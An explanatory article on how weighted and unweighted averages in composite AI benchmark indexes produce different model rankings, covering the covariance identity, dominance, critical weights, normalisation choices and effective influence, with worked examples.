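# Weighting composite scores: how priorities shape an AI benchmark's ranking, and why weighted and unweighted averages disagree

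## How separate scores become one number

A composite score is one number that an evaluator computes from an AI model's scores on several dimensions. A dimension is anything the evaluator scores separately, using one or more tests, such as coding, factual knowledge or honesty. The evaluator multiplies each dimension's score by a number called its weight, then adds the results. The weights sum to 1. An index is a composite score that someone publishes regularly, usually as a ranking of many models. Weights are the most visible way that priorities enter a ranking. Two evaluators who agree on every test result can still put different models first if they use different weights.

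The method is much older than AI benchmarks. Governments and international bodies have long used it to rank countries on competitiveness, human development or sustainability. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review of more than 160 such indexes. In *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, Munda and Nardo (2005) said that all the major international organisations were producing them, and argued that most of these indexes rest on a mistake about what a weight is. AI indexes mostly use the same formula, so the criticism applies to them too.

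### Why combine scores at all

Anyone who chooses a model based on several tests has to combine the scores somehow, if only in their head, and a published composite at least does this openly. The OECD handbook adds that people find one number easier to interpret than several separate ones, and that it helps in reaching the press and the general public. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis makes a similar case for its widely used AI index, but concedes that the index may not suit every use.

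Statisticians have never agreed on whether combining scores is worth doing. The handbook quotes a 2004 account of two camps, the aggregators and the non-aggregators, without resolving the disagreement. Aggregators think that a single number captures something real and that policy makers pay attention to it. Non-aggregators would publish only a good set of separate scores, because they regard the weighting as arbitrary.

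The non-aggregators are right that a single number leaves out a good deal of information. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index. It scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general abilities, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but suit very different uses.

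A single ranking can also obscure who asked the questions. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models by topic. The votes came from LMArena, a website where visitors see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, and the order of the models changed from topic to topic. The overall ranking therefore reflects, in good part, the preferences of programmers, which may not match those of a novelist.

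Averaging makes such losses worse because a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another, a property called compensation. The handbook warns that a composite may disguise serious failings in this way. People are more likely to mind a hidden failing in honesty than one in spelling.

### From tests to a ranking

The handbook divides the work into ten steps, some of which deal with missing data and presentation. For AI models, the index maker's core steps are to choose the dimensions, measure them, normalise the scores, weight them, combine them and rank the models.

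Choosing dimensions is a kind of weighting, since a dimension that the index maker leaves out has a weight of zero. The handbook advises deciding what to measure before looking at what data exist. In AI, benchmark makers are tempted to start with the data, because a coding test with automatic grading is cheap to run and a good test of honesty is hard to build.

Each score is an estimate, because a test contains a limited number of tasks and a model can be lucky in the ones it gets. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, points out that the top-ranked model has probably had some of this luck, so its score overstates its ability. These errors carry over into the composite score.

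The next step is normalisation, which puts scores with different units or ranges on a common scale. Seconds cannot be added to percentages, and even two percentages need rescaling if their ranges differ. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of GPQA, a test of hard science questions on which leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8, and HumanEval, a programming test on which scores run from 0.4 to 0.99. Averaging the raw figures mixes up how hard each test is with how good the models are. A higher score must also always mean a better result. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a platform for comparing language systems, therefore turns "memory used" into "memory saved" by subtracting it from the 16 gigabytes available. The choice of normalisation formula can change the ranking.

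Weighting and combining usually happen together, in a weighted average:

composite score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

By far the most common way to combine the scores is a weighted average, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x₁ is the model's normalised score on the first dimension, w₁ is that dimension's weight, and so on through all n dimensions. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The index maker calculates this average for every model and ranks the models from highest to lowest.

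The unweighted average is the same formula with every weight set to 1/n, so each weight is 0.20 with five dimensions and one third with three. The word "unweighted" is therefore slightly misleading. As the OECD handbook points out, equal weighting does not mean "no weights". Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, likewise treat equal weights as a judgement about how much each thing matters.

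Published benchmarks show this judgement at work. *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each of its five dimensions a weight of 0.20 so that no single one dominates the result. That may be a good reason, but it is a reason based on priorities. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a shop, gives 0.7 to business results, 0.2 to reliability and 0.1 to continuity, and acknowledges that these weights "encode a judgment" about what matters in that job. Replacing them with three equal weights would be a different judgement, and it would need just as much explanation.

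Equal weights are sometimes plainly the wrong choice. Ma and colleagues scored language systems on accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. They measured fairness and robustness by making small changes to a text, such as swapping a name or adding a typing error, and checking whether the system's answer stayed the same. A program that ignores the text and always gives the same answer is useless, but it is very fast, needs almost no memory, and gets a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness because nothing can change its answer. Ma and colleagues saw that equal weights would favour such programs, and put half the total weight on accuracy by default.

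### Two assistants and one priority

In this invented example, giving honesty more weight changes which of two AI assistants ranks first. Each has scores for helpfulness, honesty and speed on a common scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives honesty a weight of 0.5 and the other two dimensions 0.25 each.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Speed | Unweighted average | Honesty at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
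| Assistant A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Assistant B | 75 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78.75 |

The unweighted average of A is (90 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 80, which is higher than B's 75. With half the weight on honesty, A gets 0.25 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 75 and B gets 0.25 × 75 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 78.75, so B ranks higher. This change in order is called a rank reversal, and it can result from changing the weights, the scale or the rule for combining scores.

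Both columns are calculated correctly, and further testing would not determine which one is right. A company that wants quick drafts for its staff to check might reasonably choose A, while a clinic whose patients will believe what they read should probably choose B.

The reversal is possible only because each assistant beats the other on some dimension. If B had scored at least as high as A on all three dimensions and higher on at least one, B would dominate A, and no set of weights could put A ahead. When neither assistant dominates, it makes sense to do a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the ranking under other defensible choices to see whether it changes.

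### Whose priorities?

Three parties have a stake in the weights, and writers on the subject tend to call all of them "developers". The index maker builds the composite score and sets its weights. Saltelli and colleagues mean index makers when they write that developers attach the weights. The model developer is the company or team whose model receives the score, which is nearly always what "developer" means in news about AI. The adopter uses the ranking to choose a model. Many adopters are software developers looking for a model to build into an application, but a ministry or a hospital can also be an adopter.

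Adopters, model developers and benchmark designers want different things from the same number, so *SOTA or Luck?* advises each separately. Adopters should allow for the winner's inflated score, and model developers should claim first place only if their margin is larger than luck could produce. Benchmark designers can reduce the inflation by adding tasks, though halving it takes about four times as many. A model developer also benefits from weights that favour its own model, even if it doesn't control the index, because it can quote whichever index it leads.

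In practice, the index maker's priorities determine the weights, and anyone who adopts the index inherits those priorities. This is the main complaint of Jung and colleagues, who built a tool that lets users choose the kinds of prompt they care about, set how much each counts and see how the ranking changes. Earlier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) that each practitioner has their own utility function, a rule for how much they value any combination of qualities. People with the same goal could share a function, so there might be a leaderboard for each type of user. The separate indexes for legal, healthcare and finance work in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* come close to this.

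Dynaboard let visitors change the weights themselves. In one demonstration, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, its makers shifted weight from accuracy to speed and memory. FastText, a small and fairly inaccurate program, rose from last of seven to third, ahead of T5, which is much more accurate but needs far more memory. That order may well be better for an engineer who has to fit the program into a cheap device.

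### Importance, or a rate of exchange

The weights in a weighted average set how many points on one score make up for the loss of a point on another. If honesty has twice the weight of speed, a two-point gain in speed makes up for a one-point loss in honesty. This is different from honesty being twice as important, which is how people would probably interpret the weights.

Munda and Nardo prove this in a few lines. Take any model, lower its honesty by one point, and raise its speed by just enough points, S, to leave the composite score where it was. The loss is the weight of honesty, and the gain is S times the weight of speed. The two cancel when

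S = (weight of honesty) / (weight of speed)

With a weight of 0.5 for honesty and 0.25 each for helpfulness and speed, S is 2. Assistant A trails B by 30 points on honesty, which count as much as 60 points on the other two scores. A leads by only 45 points on helpfulness and speed combined, so it ranks below B. With equal weights, a point counts the same on every score, so A's 45-point lead outweighs its 30-point deficit and A ranks above B.

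The rate is also the same everywhere on the scale. A two-point gain in speed makes up for a one-point fall in honesty, whether from 95 to 94 or from 20 to 19. Few adopters would agree to that if asked directly.

The weights in an average depend on the units of the scores, so they do not directly measure importance. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which 100 million euros of extra GDP make up for a loss of one percentage point of protected species. If GDP is measured in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the index instead uses GDP per person, in a country of a million people, the same trade-off is one percentage point for 100 euros. The ratio of the weights falls to 100, even though protecting species is as important as before. Normalising the scores does not solve this, because the size of a normalised point still depends on the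 range of values used to normalise them.

The same thing can happen to the two assistants. Suppose 100 points of speed stand for 200 words a second, so one point is two words a second. If honesty has twice the weight of speed, a point of honesty is worth four words a second. If the index maker then rescales speed so that 100 points stand for 400 words a second, a point of honesty is worth eight, even though the published weights haven't changed.

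People sometimes read a weight in a third way, as a measure of how much a dimension decides the final order. That is the dimension's effective influence, the amount it contributes to the differences between the final scores, and it can be very different from the weight. If every model scores between 88 and 90 on honesty, honesty will hardly separate them, even at a weight of 0.5.

If weights are rates of exchange, an index maker should ask people what trades they would accept. In the method Munda and Nardo describe, the index maker shows someone two models that differ on only two dimensions, then adjusts one of the scores until the person has no preference between the models. Suppose an adopter would give up one point of honesty for two of speed, and one point of helpfulness for one of speed. Since the weights must sum to 1, they must be 0.25 for helpfulness, 0.5 for honesty and 0.25 for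 speed. In general, n dimensions need n − 1 such answers. The method assumes exact scores, which AI tests never produce, and takes much more work than asking what is important. Munda and Nardo suspect that this is why most index makers ask about importance instead.

Decancq and Lugo, who study living standards, reach a similar view in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*. They want whoever sets the weights to consider the trade-offs and state them openly, so that the public can examine them.

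GDP is also a weighted sum of very different things, but market prices supply the rates of exchange between them. Honesty in an AI assistant has no market price. Ma and colleagues instead estimated rates from the systems on their platform. They ordered the systems by accuracy and calculated how much memory, speed or fairness went with each additional point. If a point of accuracy came with half a gigabyte less memory saved, then a gigabyte saved was worth two points. These rates reflect the trade-offs the systems' builders made, which may not match those any user would want, and Ma and colleagues offered them only as a starting point for users to change.

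## Why the weighted and unweighted averages disagree

A model scores higher on the weighted average than on the unweighted one if it does best on the dimensions with the most weight. The difference has an exact formula, which also helps show whether new weights can reverse the order of two models.

### The covariance identity

As before, x₁ to xₙ are a model's scores and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which average 1/n. Let x̄ be the unweighted average of the scores. Subtracting the unweighted average from the weighted one gives

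(w₁ − 1/n)x₁ + (w₂ − 1/n)x₂ + … + (wₙ − 1/n)xₙ

Each bracket is the amount by which a dimension's weight is above or below an equal share. The brackets sum to zero, since one dimension can gain weight only if another loses it. Subtracting the same number from every score therefore leaves the total unchanged. If that number is x̄, the expression becomes

(w₁ − 1/n)(x₁ − x̄) + (w₂ − 1/n)(x₂ − x̄) + … + (wₙ − 1/n)(xₙ − x̄)

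Dividing this sum by n would give the covariance of the weights and the scores, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers tend to be high in the same places. The sum itself is n times as large, so

weighted average − unweighted average = n × covariance of weights and scores

If the covariance between the weights and a model's scores is positive, the model tends to score higher on the more heavily weighted components, so its weighted average is higher than its unweighted average. The weighted average is lower if the covariance is negative.

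Economists use the same identity to study industries. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, write an industry's productivity as the unweighted average across its firms plus a covariance between market share and productivity. Market shares serve as the weights and sum to 1. The industry's productivity is higher than the unweighted average if larger firms tend to be more productive. Their version has no n because they leave the division by n out of the covariance.

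The two invented assistants show the identity at work. Assistant A scored 90 for helpfulness, 60 for honesty and 90 for speed, an average of 80. Raising honesty's weight to 0.5 gives it 1/6 more than an equal share, and leaves the other two with 1/12 less each. A is 20 points below its own average on honesty and 10 above it on the others, so its score changes by

(1/6)(−20) + (−1/12)(10) + (−1/12)(10) = −5

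which takes it from 80 to 75. Assistant B scored 75, 90 and 60, so it is 15 points above its own average on honesty, level on helpfulness and 15 below on speed. It gains 2.5 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.75 points.

"Strong" here means strong compared with the model's own average. Even the most honest model tested would lose points when honesty gets more weight, if honesty is its lowest score. A model with the same score on every dimension gets the same total whatever the weights are.

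### Comparing two models

A ranking depends only on the gaps between models. To find the gap between two of them, take the difference on each dimension, d₁ to dₙ, and add up the differences using the weights:

gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The covariance identity also holds for differences, so the weighted gap equals the unweighted gap plus n times the covariance of the weights and the score differences. For the assistants, this second term is −8.75, because weighting lowers A's average by 5 points and raises B's by 3.75. A's unweighted lead of 5 points therefore becomes a deficit of 3.75. The ranking reverses only when the second term has the opposite sign to the unweighted gap and is larger in magnitude.

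A dominated model can never get ahead of the model that dominates it, because it doesn't score higher on any dimension. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove the converse in two lines in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. If one model is at least level with another under every possible weighting, it is at least level when all the weight is on honesty, so its honesty score is at least as high. The same argument works for every other dimension. Without dominance, then, some set of weights always reverses the order, though it may be one that nobody would defend, such as putting all the weight on speed.

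The published total doesn't show which pairs would keep their order if the weights changed. Foster and colleagues take their examples from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which gave equal weights to health, education and income. In the 2004 figures, Australia was about 0.006 ahead of Sweden, and Ireland was ahead of Canada by the same margin. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three dimensions, so it would have stayed ahead under any weights. Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, and would have overtaken it if a weight of 0.05 had been shifted to health from each of the other two dimensions.

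Dominance is also unaffected by any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores within each dimension. Two people who disagree about normalisation and about every weight must still agree on which models dominate which.

Some evaluators therefore report which models dominate others instead of a composite score. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compared 13 language models on the speed, energy use and memory use of the code they write. They argue that a single combined score would unfairly favour some uses, because a cloud service needs speed while a phone app needs to save energy. GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 of the other 12 models on the first set of programming problems and 10 on the second, and no model dominated it on either. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's votes between pairs of answers. It excludes a model only if another model is better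 on every dimension, which left three models for code, mathematics and following instructions.

Real scores contain noise, which makes dominance harder to establish than in the theorem. Rua and colleagues count a difference as a tie unless it is statistically significant, and then say that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting. That claim is strictly too strong, because on one of their problem sets Claude Fable 5.1, the dominated model, won 51% of its memory comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 50%, so a ranking based on memory alone would put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead. They treat the one-point difference as noise, and they are probably right, since all 13 models won between 49% and 51%. The tests can also miss real dominance. GLM-5.3 Flash was not dominated on the other set, but it had solved only 22 of the 70 tasks, too few for the tests to separate it from the leader.

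A model that no other model dominates may still never rank first, whatever the weights. Suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two dimensions, model B scores 30 and 90, and model C scores 55 on both. Neither A nor B dominates C. But under any weighting, at least one of them has a weighted average of 60 or more, while C's average is always 55.

### The weight at which two models tie

When neither model dominates, there is a point at which they tie, and it takes one line of algebra to find. Give one dimension the weight w and let the others share the remaining 1 − w in fixed proportions. Say that B leads by a points on that dimension, and that A leads by b points on the weighted average of the rest. The two models tie when wa = (1 − w)b, so the critical weight is

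w = b / (a + b)

B leads A by 30 points on honesty, and A leads B by an average of 22.5 points on helpfulness and speed. The critical weight for honesty, at which the two models tie, is therefore 22.5 / 52.5, or about 0.43. Of the two weights tried so far, 0.33 is below this and ranks A higher, while 0.5 is above it and ranks B higher.

This kind of calculation is routine in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe earlier work that changed one weight at a time to find the one to which the ranking is most sensitive. O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, calculate exactly how far each weight can move before the ranking changes, which earlier methods often found by trial and error. If helpfulness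 and speed share the remaining weight equally, assistant A stays ahead as long as honesty's weight is between 0 and 0.43.

With three dimensions, each set of weights is a point in a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one dimension, and the centre weights all three equally. The closer a point is to a corner, the more weight that dimension has. The points where two models tie form a straight line. If one model dominates, the line misses the inside of the triangle. Otherwise it cuts the triangle in two, and each model leads on one side.

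For the assistants, the tie line runs from the point where honesty has a weight of 1/3 and helpfulness 2/3 to the point where honesty and speed have 1/2 each. B leads on the honesty side of the line, which covers a third of the triangle's area. This does not mean B has a one-in-three chance of being the better assistant, because people don't pick weights at random. The weighted and unweighted averages disagree about a pair when the tie line runs between the triangle's centre, where all weights are equal, and the point that the index maker chose. With four dimensions, the triangle becomes a pyramid and the line a plane, but the reasoning is the same.

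### A ranking of agents that run a shop

*StoreBench* has AI agents run an online clothing shop for 30 to 45 simulated days. Its business score measures how much the shop's net assets grow, on a scale set by simple scripted programs. Reliability is the average of the on-time shipping rate and the return-handling rate. Continuity is the share of half-day periods that the agent attended. The table compares the published weights with an alternative from the paper's appendix, which moves 0.2 of the weight from business to reliability. Each model's figures are averages over 99 runs.

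| Model | Business | Reliability | Weights 0.7/0.2/0.1 | Weights 0.5/0.4/0.1 | Unweighted average (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.822 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.802 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.720 |
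| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.732 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.623 |

All seven models scored 1.000 for continuity, so it can't affect the order. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 under the published weights, but loses by 0.608 to 0.619 under the alternative weights and by 0.720 to 0.732 on the unweighted average. The unweighted averages and the tie points that follow are not in the paper, but were calculated from its component scores.

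All seven models score lower on the published weights than on the unweighted average, because business has the largest weight and is every model's weakest score, which makes the covariance between weights and scores negative. The ranking changes because the models lose different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol loses 0.194 and Gemini only 0.168, because the gap between business and reliability scores is much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference of 0.026 is about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's unweighted lead over Gemini, so Gemini ranks higher on the weighted average.

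Gemini leads by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability. The two models therefore tie when

0.042 × (weight of business) = 0.080 × (weight of reliability)

which happens when business has about 1.9 times the weight of reliability. If continuity keeps its 0.1, the tie is at about 0.59 for business and 0.31 for reliability. Rounding in the published scores could move the business figure to anywhere between 0.58 and 0.60. Under the published weights the ratio is 3.5, so one point of business makes up for 3.5 points of reliability. A shop owner who would accept that trade should prefer Gemini, and one who would give up only a point and a half of reliability should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

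The other models keep their order because of dominance. In 20 of the 21 pairs among the seven models, the higher-ranked model scores higher on both business and reliability and the same on continuity. *StoreBench* calls its ranking stable after trying three sets of weights, but the result is stronger than that, because no set of weights could reverse those 20 pairs. Putting all the weight on continuity would only make all the models tie.

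The benchmark's comparison with people is less secure. Human experts who ran the same shop scored 0.708, narrowly ahead of the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 0.700. The experts led by 0.092 on reliability and trailed by 0.015 on business. If continuity's weight stays at 0.1, DeepSeek overtakes them once the weight on business exceeds about 0.77, not far above its current 0.7. Some of the human scores also came from second attempts. If the earliest completed attempt at each task is used, the human average falls to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8.

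### Close totals and unlike profiles

Two things make a pair easy to reverse: a small gap between the totals, and a large advantage for the trailing model on some dimension. Foster and colleagues combine them in one measure. Start at the index maker's weights and move towards the corner of the triangle that suits the trailing model best. After a fraction r of the journey, the leader keeps 1 − r of its original gap, and the trailing model has gained r times its largest advantage. They tie when these are equal, which gives

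r* = gap / (gap + largest contrary difference)

An r* of 1 means dominance, and an r* near 0 means that a small change in the weights is enough to reverse the ranking. For the assistants, starting from equal weights, r* is 5 / (5 + 30), or one seventh. Moving honesty's weight one seventh of the way from 1/3 to 1 gives 0.43, the same critical weight as before.

Under this formula, a smaller lead can survive a larger change of weights if the trailing competitor's advantages are also smaller. Gemini leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 0.013, and GPT-5.6 Sol's largest advantage is 0.080, so r* is 0.14. The human experts lead DeepSeek by less, about 0.008, but DeepSeek's only advantage is 0.015, so r* is about a third.

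Close totals are most common at the top, where readers care most. Foster and colleagues found dominance in 69.8% of pairs among all 177 countries in the 2004 Human Development Index, but in only 4 of 45 pairs among the top ten. AI rankings show a similar pattern. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a leaderboard of how well models adapt their style to a prompt, the same four models come top under every composite rule, but the order of the first three depends on the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) found that even random weights close to equal changed the leader 12% of the time. Close scores have the same effect further down a ranking. *ABAQUS* (2026), which ranks languages by the resources that exist for them, keeps nearly the same overall order under equal weights (a rank correlation of 0.959) but loses most of the order within one narrow band of scores (0.220).

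Models are more likely to have different strengths when scores on the dimensions are weakly correlated. If models that are good at coding are also good at mathematics and science, then in most pairs one model scores at least as high as the other on every dimension, and the weights hardly matter. Health, education and income tend to rise together, which is why the order of so many pairs of countries did not depend on the weights.

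Finer dimensions can reveal disagreements that averaging had hidden. Foster and colleagues studied the 2008 Environmental Performance Index, whose data can be grouped into two, six or ten dimensions. One country dominated the other in 47.4% of pairs with two dimensions, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten. The share falls only if the new dimensions rank some countries differently, because replacing a dimension with two identical copies and splitting its weight between them changes nothing.

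The shop benchmark has the same property. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dominates Claude Opus 4.8 on business, reliability and continuity, but Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher in four of the 11 scenarios: a failed supplier, a silent crash in demand, a trade war, and a combination of several shocks. It averages 0.694 over those four, against DeepSeek's 0.630. With equal weights, the four scenarios make up 4/11 of the total, or about 0.36. If an adopter expected trouble and raised their combined weight above about 0.58, Claude Opus 4.8 would rank first. Each scenario score is based on only nine runs, so some of Claude's lead in these four may be luck.

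## Weights that nobody chose: scale, spread and the division into categories

An index has weights besides the published ones. Its maker sets them, often without meaning to, by choosing a scale for each dimension and sorting the tests into categories. These hidden weights can change the models' ranking even if the published weights stay the same.

### Stretching a scale

Rescaling a dimension changes its rate of exchange, as it did with the assistants' speed scores. If an index maker doubles every model's coding score but keeps coding's weight at w, a model that originally scored x gets 2wx from coding instead of wx, the same as if the weight had doubled. Adding 10 points to every model's coding score raises all the totals equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

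Most normalisation formulas combine these two operations. They subtract some number a from the score and divide the result by another number b, so the dimension contributes

w(x − a)/b = (w/b)x − wa/b

The last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the order. The ranking is therefore the same as if the raw scores were weighted in proportion to w/b, although most readers see only w.

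Artificial Analysis has to choose how to scale AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that carries 15% of its index. The test produces an Elo rating, which is calculated by comparing models in pairs, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 1,000. To fit this rating into the index, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is then worth 0.75 points on the index's 100-point scale, as much as a 5-point lead on FrontierCode, a coding test that also carries 15%. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same Elo lead would be worth 1.5 index points. The firm reserves the right to revise these numbers as models improve, which could change how much the test counts even if its weight stays at 15%.

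### One set of scores, three leaders

Subtracting a chance baseline puts a model that only guesses at 0 and a perfect model at 1:

(score − chance score) / (maximum score − chance score)

*La Leaderboard* (2025), a ranking of models for Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses a chance score of 1/n for multiple-choice questions with n options, and 0 for tasks where the model writes its own answer. The formula corrects for guessing. A model that knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest scores p + (1 − p)/n on average, and the formula converts that back to p. It also multiplies the test's weight by n/(n − 1), which is 2 for yes-or-no questions, 1.33 for four options and 1.11 for ten.

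Min-max scaling gives the worst model in the comparison 0 and the best 1:

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

A z-score tells how far a model is from the average of the group, in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

(score − mean score) / standard deviation

The table shows the results of all three for four invented models. The knowledge test consists of yes-or-no questions, so its chance score is 50, while the coding test has a chance score of 0. Each test has a weight of 0.5 throughout. Values in the min-max column are multiplied by 100.

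| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Raw average | Chance baseline subtracted | Min-max | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | **75.0** | 60 | 50.0 | 0.08 |
| B | 81 | 68 | 74.5 | **65** | 74.4 | **0.60** |
| C | 86 | 50 | 68.0 | 61 | **75.0** | 0.56 |
| D | 70 | 20 | 45.0 | 30 | 0.0 | −1.25 |

A leads on the raw scores, B after the chance correction and on z-scores, and C after min-max scaling. The leader changes because each method changes how many coding points one knowledge point is worth. It is worth one on the raw scores and two after the chance correction. With z-scores it is worth 3.24, because the standard deviations are 22.6 for coding and 6.98 for knowledge. With min-max scaling it is worth 3.75, because the ranges are 60 and 16. B leads C by 18 points on coding and trails by 5 on knowledge, so C overtakes B when a knowledge point is worth more than 3.6 coding points,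 which happens only with min-max scaling. Equal weights on the min-max scores are equivalent to weights of 0.79 for knowledge and 0.21 for coding on the raw scores.

None of the four columns is neutral. Raw scores implicitly give more weight to tests with more headroom, where models can still differ a lot, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes. Min-max scaling tends to do the opposite. The OECD handbook warns that it can widen a narrow range of scores, and so increase the test's effect on the total more than z-scores would. If all the models score between 88 and 90 on honesty, min-max scaling stretches those two points across the whole range from 0 to 1, even when the gap is mostly luck.

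The chance correction is easier to justify than the others because it depends only on the test, but it still changes rankings. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, once a very popular ranking of downloadable models. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why the leaderboard was switching from raw to chance-corrected scores, and says the switch "can be seen as changing the weight assigned to each benchmark". On the raw averages, the two hardest tests appeared to be MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro. After the correction, they were MATH Level 5 and GPQA, because most models of the time did little better than guess on GPQA.

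In Hugging Face's own worked example, one model scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options, and another scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25. The formula turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, so the new averages are 2 and −5, and the first model's lead grows. The second model gets ahead, as Hugging Face says it does, only if the leaderboard also raises every score below chance to 0. That rule is reasonable, because a score of 40 out of 100 on a two-option test probably comes from unlucky guessing. But it is a separate decision from the formula, and no fixed change of weights can reproduce it.

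An index maker can also publish more than one version. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) gives both plain and min-max averages for each ability. The two disagree on machine translation, which suggests that a model with a high plain average was not consistently the best across individual translation tasks.

### How one model can reorder the others

A chance score depends only on the test, but the lowest score, highest score, mean and standard deviation also depend on which models are included, so they can change whenever a model is added or removed.

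Without D in the table, min-max scaling ties A and C at 50 and puts B first with 64.4. Adding D back moves C ahead of B, although D is no better than any of the others on either test. D's low coding score stretches the coding range from 30 points to 60, which halves the value of every coding point and so hurts B more than C. Z-scores are a little steadier here, since B leads with or without D, but adding D still moves C from just behind A to well ahead of it.

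Published benchmarks use both methods. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, gives the best model in each setting a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. *ScoringBench* (2026), which tests models that make predictions from tables of data, computes z-scores across the models on each dataset. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* sets the average model on each task at 50 and counts each standard deviation as 10 points. If several strong models are added and the scores are recomputed, an older model can drop from 60 to 55 even though its answers haven't changed.

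Replacing scores with places has the same weakness. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by their average place on accuracy, response time and answer length. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2 reversed their order in the overall ranking. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

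The usual remedy is to fix the reference points in advance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each test so that a model the developers want to match scores 0 and a stronger one, their current target, scores 1. Other models can score below 0 or above 1, and adding a model doesn't change the others' scores. The scale still implicitly weights the tests, though. If the two reference models score close together on a test, each raw point on that test counts for a lot. The report also warns that totals are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

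### Effective influence

The exact formula for a dimension's effective influence, as a share of the differences between the models' totals, is

effective influence = weight × covariance(dimension, total) / variance(total)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The shares sum to 1. The total is the sum of the weighted dimensions, so their covariances with it add up to the total's covariance with itself, which is its variance. If every model has the same score on a dimension, the covariance is zero and so is the influence.

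*StoreBench*, the shop-running test, gives business a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. For the seven models on it, the effective influences are about 0.87, 0.13 and 0. Continuity has no influence because all the models tied on it, and reliability has less influence than its weight because the models differ less on it than on business.

In the invented table, raw scores with equal weights give coding an influence of 0.89 and knowledge 0.11. Most of that comes from D, whose coding score is far below the rest. Without D, coding has 1.82 and knowledge −0.82. Knowledge's share is negative because, among A, B and C, the models with higher knowledge scores have much lower coding scores, and therefore lower totals.

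Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, made this kind of mismatch the centre of a critique of composite scores. They argue that, whatever importance the weights are meant to express, a dimension's actual importance depends on how widely its scores spread and how they correlate with the others. Their example is a university dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the other two, but its formula gives 1/9.)

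Z-scores would fix that problem by giving all three the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the effective influences are 0.23 for publications and 0.39 for each of the others. A researcher could fairly complain that the dean's equal weights undervalue research, even after standardisation.

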